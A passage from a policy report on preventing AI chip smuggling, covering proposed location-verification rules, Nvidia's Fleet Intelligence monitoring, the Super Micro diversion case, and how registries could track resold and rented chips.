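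| 2 | 18,050 | 882 | 95% | 10,196 | 64% |
| 3 | 17,148 | 26 | 99.8% | 9,808 | 64% |

When some chips are at isolated sites, the second check rules out most of the random faults and the third adds nothing. Someone who assumed that missed checks were independent would be almost certain after three misses that a chip had been diverted, and would be wrong about more than one chip in three. Chips in storage would have a similar effect, as would a long power cut that stopped thousands of chips in one building from responding.

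Commerce could remove much of this error by checking isolated sites another way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, suggests on-site audits for air-gapped data centres. If audits replaced pings for all 9,800 isolated chips, about 98 per cent of the chips that missed two pings would be diverted ones. But an operator could then avoid the pings by falsely claiming to be isolated, so an inspector would need to visit before Commerce granted the exemption and periodically afterwards.

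Staffing would limit how many leads BIS could pursue. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees under the March text, at a total cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention visits to data centres. In the example above, one round of pings would leave 48,400 chips to explain, or 4,840 for each new employee. Chips sit in clusters, so there would be far fewer sites to check, but BIS would still have to rely on exporters or a third party to resolve most of the innocent cases first.

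### The argument over feasibility and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill on 3 March 2026, three weeks before the committee vote. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing to require costly and unproven features could damage global trust in American chips.

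Foster says that Nvidia took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in November. He recalled that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is weak evidence of Nvidia's official position because he is a cosponsor of the bill.

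It is more believable as an engineering judgement, because other evidence points the same way. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmark servers, and that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. IAPS reached a similar conclusion about software. None of this fully answers the SIA, because being able to send pings is different from having tested them on a million chips whose holders don't want to be found. The AI Frontiers article also argues that even an imperfect system would give BIS earlier signals and raise a smuggler's risk of being caught.

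The bill's flexibility also weakens the objection to on-chip mandates, because Commerce could accept audits and company statements. But the more exporters choose methods in which the chip signs nothing, the more the system depends on auditors and on companies telling the truth.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection about security. Companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the location of chips in sensitive government or military systems, or disable them. The group was also alarmed that the Senate bill ordered a study of ways to modify the functionality of diverted chips. The June amendment calls for a study of ways to *prevent* tampering and disabling, and does not direct the Secretary to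 require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, went further, arguing that the proposal was not viable and risked doing more harm than good.

Supporters reject any comparison with the Clipper chip, but their reply does not address the risk of a flaw in the new firmware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This assurance fits the 2025 wording better than the later texts. Under those, a chip's unexplained failure to respond could be enough for a report, and Commerce could keep its own record of each chip's location.

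Nvidia has meanwhile built its own monitoring system, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed the system to help detect and prevent smuggling. He also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

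## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: from an optional tool to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence began as maintenance software. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor their GPUs' power, temperature, utilisation and errors. The software could read data but not change how a GPU worked, and Nvidia said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Nvidia told Reuters at the time that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling. This comes from Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

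Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free of charge. Early users included Lambda and IREN, which rent out AI chips. In its release post, Nvidia presented the service as a way to find overheating, failing or idle GPUs, and did not mention export controls. In October, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether the software could prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny, the company did not answer directly but said that known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

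On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling and diversion. (A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips.) Nvidia said customers can use the software to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance overhaul is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

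Missing reports matter much more under the new purpose. An owner who uses the software to catch overheating mainly harms itself by switching it off. But a smuggler is unlikely to keep the software running on a diverted GPU, so the GPU would either stop reporting or never start.

### From the GPU to the dashboard

The data reach Nvidia in five steps.

1. The owner installs a small program, called the agent, on each server that holds GPUs, and enrols the server with Nvidia's cloud service. The agent's source code is public, so anyone can check what it collects.
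2. The agent reads telemetry. On its page for the agent, Nvidia lists the GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error codes, as well as the server's processor, disk and network use. The agent sends these figures to the cloud service in near real time.
3. For the integrity check, the agent asks the GPU for evidence. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration with a device key that Nvidia has certified.
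4. The evidence goes to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference values. Nvidia creates these when it builds the GPU's firmware.
5. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the owner sees the result on a dashboard. The check runs once a day, or whenever the owner requests it.

The dashboard therefore combines facts that the GPU has signed with figures that come from software on the host.

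| Information | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which GPU this is | The device key and its certificate | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Firmware and configuration | Measurements on the GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Power, temperature and utilisation | Readings that the agent collects on the host | No |
| Drivers, disk and network use | The host's operating system | No |
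| Pass or fail | Nvidia's attestation service | No, this is Nvidia's verdict on the evidence |

The utilisation figures amount to a simple usage log, but they are only as trustworthy as the host, and passing an integrity check does not show that they are accurate.

Attestation works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but not on Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100. Nvidia supports Hopper for telemetry only and does not explain why. A neocloud with only H100s could install the agent on every server and still have no signed evidence to show an auditor.

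It is also unclear how the system establishes location. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones" of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. Like the asset tags in NIST's reports, a zone records where a machine was supposed to be at enrolment, and the machine may have moved since. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server telemetry and signal delay to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

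A fast reply sets a maximum distance to the GPU only if the GPU itself signs the reply. If only the agent replies, the maximum applies to the server running the agent, and Nvidia has to trust the host's report that the GPU is in that server. It is unclear from Nvidia's announcement and release post whether the GPU signs the reply.

### Three servers in one data centre

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia has enrolled its three eight-GPU servers. On Wednesday morning, the first server, a Blackwell machine, has passed its daily check and reports 90 per cent utilisation. The second, a Hopper machine, reports the same utilisation but has no integrity result. The third, another Blackwell machine, passed its check on Monday, but its agent has sent nothing since 2 a.m. on Tuesday.

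| Server | What Nvidia can conclude | What the owner can conclude | What BIS can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, passed | Eight genuine GPUs had approved firmware when the check ran | The same, and it also knows where the server is | The same as Nvidia, if it sees the evidence or trusts the verdict |
| Hopper, telemetry only | A host that this customer enrolled is sending figures about eight Hopper GPUs | Whether the GPUs are really there, by looking | That records of the GPUs exist, which an inspector would have to confirm |
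| Blackwell, agent stopped | Contact ended at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, for an unknown reason | Probably the reason, after logging in or visiting the rack | Nothing, unless Nvidia or the owner reports the gap |

In every case, the owner knows the most and BIS knows the least. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a source of records for BIS audits, but has not announced that BIS will be able to see the dashboard. If the neocloud restarts the agent on Thursday and an auditor arrives on Friday, the third server's current status will look normal. The auditor would also need to ask for the server's history, which should show the gap because the service can graph past downtime.

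A new integrity check on Thursday would show that the same eight GPUs were back in contact and running approved firmware, but not where they had been for two days or what they had computed.

Nvidia describes two possible outcomes of an integrity check, pass and fail, and neither applies to a GPU that has supplied no evidence. If the owner reported only the share of completed checks that the GPUs passed on Wednesday, the figure would be 100 per cent, even though only eight of its 24 GPUs had passed one. A more useful report would list eight GPUs that passed, eight that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest and eight that should have sent evidence but did not. The last two groups need different responses, because repeated requests to the Hopper server will never produce a signature, while the Blackwell server that sent no evidence may only need a restart.

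### What Nvidia has published about missed reports

Nvidia has announced who must use Fleet Intelligence, but its announcement and product pages contain very little about what happens if a customer does not.

| Question | What Nvidia has published |
|---|---|
| Who must use it? | Neoclouds outside the US |
| When does the requirement start? | No date |
| How long may a GPU go without reporting? | No limit; the integrity check normally runs daily |
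| Who gets a warning? | Customers can opt in to alerts about errors and failures |
| Will Nvidia visit the site? | It will continue its checks at customer sites, but has not tied them to missed reports |
| Will the customer lose supply or support? | No stated penalty |
| Will Nvidia tell BIS about a missed report? | No specific commitment |

Some of these details may be in contracts that Nvidia has not made public. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a neocloud is breaking a rule when one of its GPUs does not report its use.

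Nvidia's announcement also does not define "non-US Neocloud provider", so it is unclear whether the term covers a US company's data centre in Malaysia. It would presumably exclude a foreign manufacturer or university that buys GPUs for its own use. If so, a smuggler's front company could avoid the requirement by describing itself as something other than a neocloud.

It is also unclear what counts as using the software. The agent can work offline, writing telemetry to local files, which would suit an isolated data centre. But the integrity check needs a connection to Nvidia's attestation service, so the files would contain only what the host had recorded. Nvidia has not explained whether an isolated neocloud could meet the requirement this way or would need visits from inspectors instead.

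A GPU that its owner never enrols is harder to notice than one that stops reporting. If a neocloud buys 5,000 GPUs and enrols 4,600, all 4,600 could report every day and the dashboard would not show that 400 are missing. Nvidia would have to compare the dashboard with a list of what the neocloud bought. Nvidia certifies the GPUs' keys, so it should know which GPUs exist. But other companies build the GPUs into servers and sell the servers, so Nvidia would also need those companies' delivery records to know who should be reporting.

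Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but gives no breakdown by country or generation. Tavenner cites a very uncertain estimate of the number of smuggled chips that is more than four times Nvidia's figure. Nvidia's figure also dates from when the tool was voluntary, and owners who choose to be monitored are probably not typical of those a regulator worries about.

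Nvidia could still use data from the existing fleet to decide how long a GPU may go without reporting before it is inspected. Fleet Intelligence gathers anonymous data on faults across its users to predict failures. The same records could show how often honest owners' GPUs stop reporting and how soon they resume. If 1 per cent of 100,000 GPUs failed to report on a typical day, an inspection after every missed check would mean investigating 1,000 GPUs a day. If 99 per cent of those resumed reporting within a week, a one-week limit would leave about ten from each day's group to investigate. These percentages are invented, but Nvidia is well placed to measure the real ones, and publishing them would let others judge whether its deadline was reasonable.

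### What Huang told the Senate

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China. He told senators that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports him saying that it is difficult to track chips that pass through computer manufacturers, data centres and cloud companies.

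CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Huang also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China. If he is right, most diversion happens among resellers and companies that Nvidia does not deal with directly. A requirement for neoclouds would catch some of these cases, because a GPU that left a neocloud's data centre would stop reporting from there. It would do little about servers that distributors divert before a neocloud installs them.

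Nvidia has dealt with at least one customer that appeared to resist inspection. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips, is under US investigation over suspected smuggling and has denied wrongdoing. Huang testified at the hearing that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and formed the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". NPR reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

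Huang said at the hearing that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia therefore stopped sales because of the resistance to inspection, without having to decide where any chip had gone. It could likewise stop sales to a customer whose Fleet Intelligence agent has not reported for a long time. That would be fairer if customers knew the rule beforehand, since a stopped agent is a much weaker sign of resistance than keeping an inspector away from a server.

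### How much pressure a seller can apply

Refusing future sales works best against customers that expect to keep buying. Suppose a neocloud hopes to earn $40 million from Nvidia's next generation of GPUs and could make $4 million by diverting some of the GPUs it already has. If getting caught would cost it the whole $40 million, diversion is unprofitable once the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. A front company that never planned a second order would lose nothing from a ban on future sales, however good the detection. Nvidia may therefore have the least influence over the companies most likely to smuggle.

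Nvidia could also take away a customer's partner status. That would matter to a neocloud that uses its relationship with Nvidia to attract business, but much less to one that serves a few private clients.

Withholding software updates would affect GPUs that the customer already owns. The GPUs would keep working with their existing software, but over time they might become less secure or unable to run newer programs. Withholding updates would also interfere with the monitoring. Nvidia describes the integrity check as showing that a GPU's configuration is up to date as well as free of tampering. A customer denied updates could eventually fail the check because of Nvidia's own penalty, and an auditor might mistake the old firmware for a sign of tampering.

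The strongest pressure to use Fleet Intelligence may come from the government, before a sale. In November the Commerce Department introduced remote access rules that also require an export licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said it would gladly adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. If BIS made continued reporting a condition of the licence, stopping the agent could breach US rules as well as cause a problem with a supplier. Neither Nvidia nor BIS has announced such a condition.

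According to Bot Mutiny, Representative Bill Foster plans to go further and introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. A chip could connect only after a check that the licence is valid. As with offline licensing, a front company could then lose its licence after the sale. Fleet Intelligence cannot enforce such a requirement, because its agent only reads data.

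### A seller that checks its own customers

Nvidia sells the GPUs, certifies the device keys, creates the reference values, runs the attestation service and keeps the records. This arrangement has practical advantages, because Nvidia knows its hardware better than anyone else and can introduce the system without waiting for Congress. It also has reasons to take diversion seriously, including possible penalties and the prospect of stricter laws. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026) describes a framework that Nvidia set out after the hearings, in which chipmakers must ensure that their customers comply with export controls.

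But Nvidia earns money from the customers it would have to investigate. This conflict of interest matters less for a GPU that sends evidence, because another organisation could check Nvidia's verdict. The owner could send the same signed evidence to BIS, which could verify it with Nvidia's certificates and reference values. BIS would have to trust Nvidia to supply the correct certificates and values, but not to report every result honestly.

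A GPU that does not report leaves no such evidence for anyone to recheck. Someone at Nvidia has to decide how many days without a report are too many and whether to believe the customer's explanation. A strict decision could lose the company a large order, while a lenient one may never be discovered. Huang said in his written statement that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to buyers it thought were diverting them to China or would do so. This standard depends on what the company believes, so a seller that investigates less can meet it more easily. A published deadline would reduce the problem, because an outsider could check whether Nvidia had acted when the deadline passed.

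The Megaspeed case shows how much judgement is involved. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, at least five months later. An investigation does not establish guilt, and Nvidia may have had good reasons to wait for more information. An independent verifier might have waited too, but it would not have been earning money from the sales.

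Nvidia has created a board committee on export compliance and is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. A new intelligence team will monitor supply chains and coordinate with governments on possible diversions. These people may be able to resist pressure from the sales staff, but they all answer to Nvidia, whose sales are at stake.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks, and this arrangement would also suit Fleet Intelligence. The third party could receive the signed evidence directly and apply a public deadline to every customer, while Nvidia continued to supply the reference values and the maintenance service. The third party would also need its own list of the GPUs that should be reporting. Nvidia and the server makers could provide the first version from their sales records, but the list would start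 to go out of date as soon as a customer resold a GPU.

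## Resold hardware: the key stays the same while the owner changes

A sales record can be wrong from the day someone writes it. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that appeared in the paperwork as the final customer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* calls the buyer Company-1 and alleges that its purchases from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors gave a value for only some of the servers they say went to China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

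Super Micro Computer, the manufacturer, has acknowledged that the case concerns two employees and a contractor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Wally Liaw, a company co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, the contractor. Prosecutors allege they staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses after the real servers had left for China. Super Micro's auditors saw some of the replicas in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes.

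Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not confirm every detail in the indictment or establish anyone else's guilt. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

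### What a signed reply would have exposed

A replica contains no working GPU, so it has no device key and cannot sign a nonce. An inspector with a list of the keys that Super Micro had shipped could have picked a few servers at random and asked each to sign a nonce. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, five such checks would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one replica.

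The servers were supposedly in storage. A boxed server has no power, so it would not be expected to report. To check them, the inspector would have had to unpack some and plug them in, or take them somewhere with enough electricity. The inspector would also have had to connect to each server directly or time its reply, because a valid signature alone does not show that a chip is in the room.

The indictment also describes deceptions that did not involve hardware. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* lists false leases, which made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space, and a "friendly" auditor whom Chang allegedly arranged.

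| Alleged deception | Would signed replies have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Replica servers | Yes, if the inspector switched them on and knew which keys to expect |
| Serial numbers moved to replicas | Yes, because moving a sticker does not move the key |
| Documents naming Company-1 as the end user | No, because a signature identifies a chip and not its user |
| False leases for data-centre space | Not directly, though months of silence from "installed" chips would have raised questions |
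| A friendly auditor | Only if the evidence went straight to an independent verifier |
| Shipment to China in unmarked boxes | No, because chips in transit do not reply |

Even good inspections would probably have detected the problem late, because a real server could have passed every check until the day Company-1 packed it up. Regular location checks might have detected it sooner, since by the August audit the servers that left in April and May would have not responded, or responded slowly, for about three months.

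### How many chips have been diverted

*Diversion and resale* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI published in April, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates with 90 per cent confidence that the smuggled chips that reached China through 2025 had the computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. That corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, since a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100.

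The estimate combines two calculations, each run many times with random values for the uncertain inputs.

- **Diversion.** Epoch AI added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median result was 530,000.
- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median result was 700,000.

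The diversion estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all diversion, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If the accurate allegations covered 200,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and two million at 10 per cent.

Two cases also make up most of the list of allegations. The Super Micro case accounts for half of it and Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that Nvidia stopped supplying, for almost 40 per cent. Sun's plea, which came after Epoch AI's report, makes the Super Micro entry more credible. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that it diverted nothing. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports guilty pleas from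 the Texas company Hao Global and its owner, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips in that case, less than 1 per cent of the list.

Customs records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, though customs figures can disagree for other reasons.

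The Megaspeed entry also shows the limits of counting GPUs. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, but the counts don't identify which ones. If Nvidia had collected a signed reply from each GPU it found, it could list the missing keys and watch for replies signed with them from other locations.

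### What goes wrong at a sale

A device key identifies a chip for life, but almost everything else in a monitoring system is tied to the chip's owner, including the registry entry, the account that the reporting software uses and the legal duty to report. When the chip is resold, its key and firmware stay the same, so its evidence looks the same as before and someone has to tell the verifier about the sale.

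Chips can change hands in large batches. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. CNAS also found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, where the average server listing offered about 1,200 GPUs. It warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

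The simplest failure is an outdated record. If a cloud company in Ireland sells a server to a company in Brazil and nobody updates the registry, the chip will appear far from its approved location. The verifier will contact the Irish company, which may no longer know where the server is.

The buyer may also never enrol. It might not know that it has to report, or it might have no such duty, for example if it is a university that bought a neocloud's old GPUs. The verifier would see two years of reliable reports and then none, which is also what it would see if the chip had been diverted.

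If the buyer keeps the seller's software running, a resold chip may continue to send evidence through the seller's account, so its reports appear under the wrong name. The verifier has no reason to suspect a sale, because the key is genuine, the firmware is approved and the reports arrive on time. The seller can also see how much the buyer, who may be a competitor, uses the hardware.

A registry may have one entry for an eight-GPU server, even though each GPU has its own device key. If a dealer sells four of the GPUs to one buyer and four to another, both buyers have a partial claim to the same entry. A registry that lists each GPU separately avoids this but has eight times as many entries to maintain. The registry must also be updated when a repair replaces a GPU.

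A company can also change hands while its chips stay where they are. A registry that records only the immediate owner's name would not show this change, because the name would still be correct even though different people controlled the hardware. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

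In each of these cases, a buyer can inherit a problem that began under someone else. It may buy a chip in good faith and learn that the chip is flagged only after connecting it to the verifier.

### Four ways to keep track of an owner

The cheapest remedy is a mandatory transfer notice. The law would require the seller, the buyer or both to report each sale to the authorities, including each chip's identity and new location. Requiring both to file is more useful because the authorities can compare the notices and investigate any mismatch. If a seller reports transferring 80 GPUs and the buyer acknowledges 72, they would need to trace the other eight. Notices would be much less effective if the buyer and seller colluded, since both could file the same false statement.

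A central chip registry would combine these notices with the chip's reporting history. If only officials could read it, a buyer would still have to rely on the seller's word, but opening it to everyone would let criminals and foreign governments look up the location of sensitive computing sites. A reasonable compromise would let a seller authorise a particular buyer to check a particular chip. The buyer would see any flags and their dates, but not the chip's earlier locations.

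CSET recommends a central body that would know each chip's intended location and report a misplaced chip, however many owners the chip had. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could fill this role, and CSET presents centralisation as a way to reduce noncompliance. If the duty to report instead passed to each new owner, and each had a 95 per cent chance of taking it over correctly, three handovers in a row would succeed only about 86 per cent of the time. A central body removes these handovers, but it would still need transfer notices to learn about each sale.

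An ownership voucher proves who is entitled to control a device. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, uses these vouchers in FIDO Device Onboard, a standard for connecting new devices to their owners' management systems.

1. The maker creates a voucher for the device and stores a hash of its own public key inside the device.
2. When the maker sells the device, it adds an entry containing the buyer's public key and signs the entry.
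3. If the buyer sells the device unopened, it adds and signs an entry for the next buyer in the same way.
4. When the final buyer connects the device, the device checks every signature back to the maker. The buyer must also prove that it holds the private key matching the last entry.

A thief could not produce a valid entry because the rightful owner would not have signed one, but a front company could if the maker had sold it the device. Company-1 would have had a genuine voucher for every server it bought. It could have shipped the servers to China without adding another entry, and the vouchers would still have named Company-1 as the owner.

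The standard also focuses on the device's transfer from the factory to its first user. After setup, the device normally replaces its ownership credentials, and a later resale begins with a new voucher. To trace an AI chip through its whole life, a registry would have to collect the old vouchers and link them to the permanent device key.

### One chip with three owners

Suppose a chip has a trustworthy meter, which no GPU on sale has yet, and writes one signed log entry a day. Company A owns it for the first 400 days and reports every day. Company B then buys it and reports through day 519. No reports arrive for the next 90 days. They resume on day 610, and on day 700 B sells the chip to company C.

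| What is in place | What C can learn before it pays | What C still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Whatever B chooses to say | Whether there was a gap at all |
| Transfer notices | A sold the chip to B on day 400 | Whether B reported its use |
| Chip registry | No evidence arrived for 90 days while B was the owner | Why, and where the chip was |
| One responsible body | The same, and whether anyone investigated and what they found | Anything the investigation missed |
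| Ownership vouchers, all preserved | The maker sold the chip to A, A to B, and B can sign it over to C | Whether B reported its use |

The comparison assumes that C has permission to see the records. C would benefit from having both a voucher and a registry, because the voucher would show that B had the right to sell and the registry would show the gap. Only the central body would have had a duty to investigate while B still had the chip and an inspector could have visited.

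C could learn more from the chip's log. Suppose entry 519 gives a running total of 10,900 active hours, and the next entry that B submitted is number 610, with 22 active hours that day and a running total of 13,042. The 90 missing entries cover 2,120 active hours, or about 23.6 hours a day, so B withheld reports while the chip was busy. If the next entry had instead been number 520, with almost no increase in the total, the chip had probably been without power. In either case, C could not determine the chip's location from these numbers.

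C should ask for this information before paying. Once B has the money, it has little reason to help and may no longer exist.

### How to clear a flag

The registry might flag the chip for the missing 90 days. If C has to explain the gap to clear the flag, C will probably fail, because the missing records belong to B. An honest buyer could then own a permanently suspect chip, even if the chip answered every request for the next five years.

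A fairer system would separate the chip's present status from its history. C could restore the chip to good standing by showing that it has the right key, runs approved firmware and is where C says it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that accurate location reports could let owners give evidence that nobody has diverted their chips. If a timed reply was too slow to confirm the location, an inspector could visit. The 90-day gap would stay in the registry under B's name and count against B if B applied to buy more chips.

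This approach removes the flag even though the chip may have spent three months in a forbidden country, because keeping the chip flagged would punish C for something only B could have prevented. B should still face an investigation, because returning the chip does not undo a violation. However, a chip that someone may have altered during the gap would need a physical examination before anyone trusted its replies.

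IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to find stolen or missing chips. If A had reported the chip stolen and C's enrolment revealed its location, a valid signature would not prove who owned it, so the registry should show an ownership dispute and leave the decision to a court.

Only people who do not gain from a sale should be able to clear a flag, and the registry should record who cleared it, when and on what evidence. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer's compliance team placed holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Liaw ran business development, so if the allegation is true, someone with an interest in the sales helped to remove a warning about them.

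Owners also need a deadline for a decision, because a backlog could otherwise keep honest companies from selling flagged hardware for months. But if the flag lapsed after two weeks, a smuggler would only have to wait. A regulator could instead allow a provisional sale after two weeks if the buyer agreed to an inspection and to keep the chip in an approved country. The buyer could then use the chip while the inquiry continued.

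### Who pays when a flagged chip cannot be sold

Suppose C paid $20,000 for the chip and the flag reduces its lawful resale value to $5,000. If the law does nothing, C bears the $15,000 loss because C has the chip.

B is the obvious company to cover the loss, since it controlled the chip during the gap. C's purchase contract could require B to refund the price if a flag from B's period of ownership was discovered later. That would work if B was a well-established cloud company, but not if it was a front that had closed its bank account. C could also hold back part of the payment until the chip had enrolled and passed its first checks. Holding back $4,000 would cover only about a quarter of the loss, but it would give B a reason to disclose the gap before the sale.

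Making buyers bear the loss would encourage them to check the registry, but only if it was accurate and open to them. If C checked on the day of purchase and found no flag, it did all it reasonably could, even if the chip was later flagged for B's earlier conduct. The authorities could protect such a buyer by allowing it to keep and resell the chip after an inspection. Without the inspection, a smuggler could clear a chip's record by selling it to a friendly company.

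It is harder to decide who should bear the losses when a flag results from the verifier's mistake. If the verifier's server went down for a week and the verifier flagged thousands of chips for missing reports, their owners could lose sales. Hoefer warns that legitimate firms would have to spend time and money reporting false positives. A verifier that paid nothing for its mistakes would have little financial reason to avoid them, but one that had to cover every lost sale might hesitate to flag anything. Compensation with a fixed upper limit, such as the cost of storing and financing the chip during the delay, would give the verifier some reason to avoid mistakes while making it less reluctant to flag chips.

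The risk grows when a buyer purchases whole servers. If each GPU had an independent 1 per cent chance of carrying an undisclosed flag, an eight-GPU server would have about an 8 per cent chance of containing at least one flagged GPU. But flags would tend to affect whole batches, so fewer servers would contain flagged GPUs, and those that did might contain eight. A buyer who could remove one flagged GPU and sell the other seven would lose much less than a buyer who had to set aside the whole server.

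A flag that nobody can clear may also lead to more smuggling. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and that resale prices there can be about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A company with a flagged chip worth $5,000 on the lawful market could therefore receive an illegal offer several times higher. Most companies would refuse, but a struggling one might accept. The regulator could reduce the temptation by clearing chips quickly and offering to buy those it could not clear.

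## Rented hardware: the owner, the host and the tenant each control part of the record

A company in Shanghai can use an AI chip in Malaysia by renting time on it over the internet. The chip's registry entry stays correct, because neither the owner nor the location has changed. But the customer who decides what the chip computes may change every few days.

For years, US export controls let data centres abroad rent computing capacity to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying this capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia therefore needed no licence to let a customer in Shanghai use a chip remotely, even if exporting that chip to Shanghai would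 have required one.

### The remote access rule

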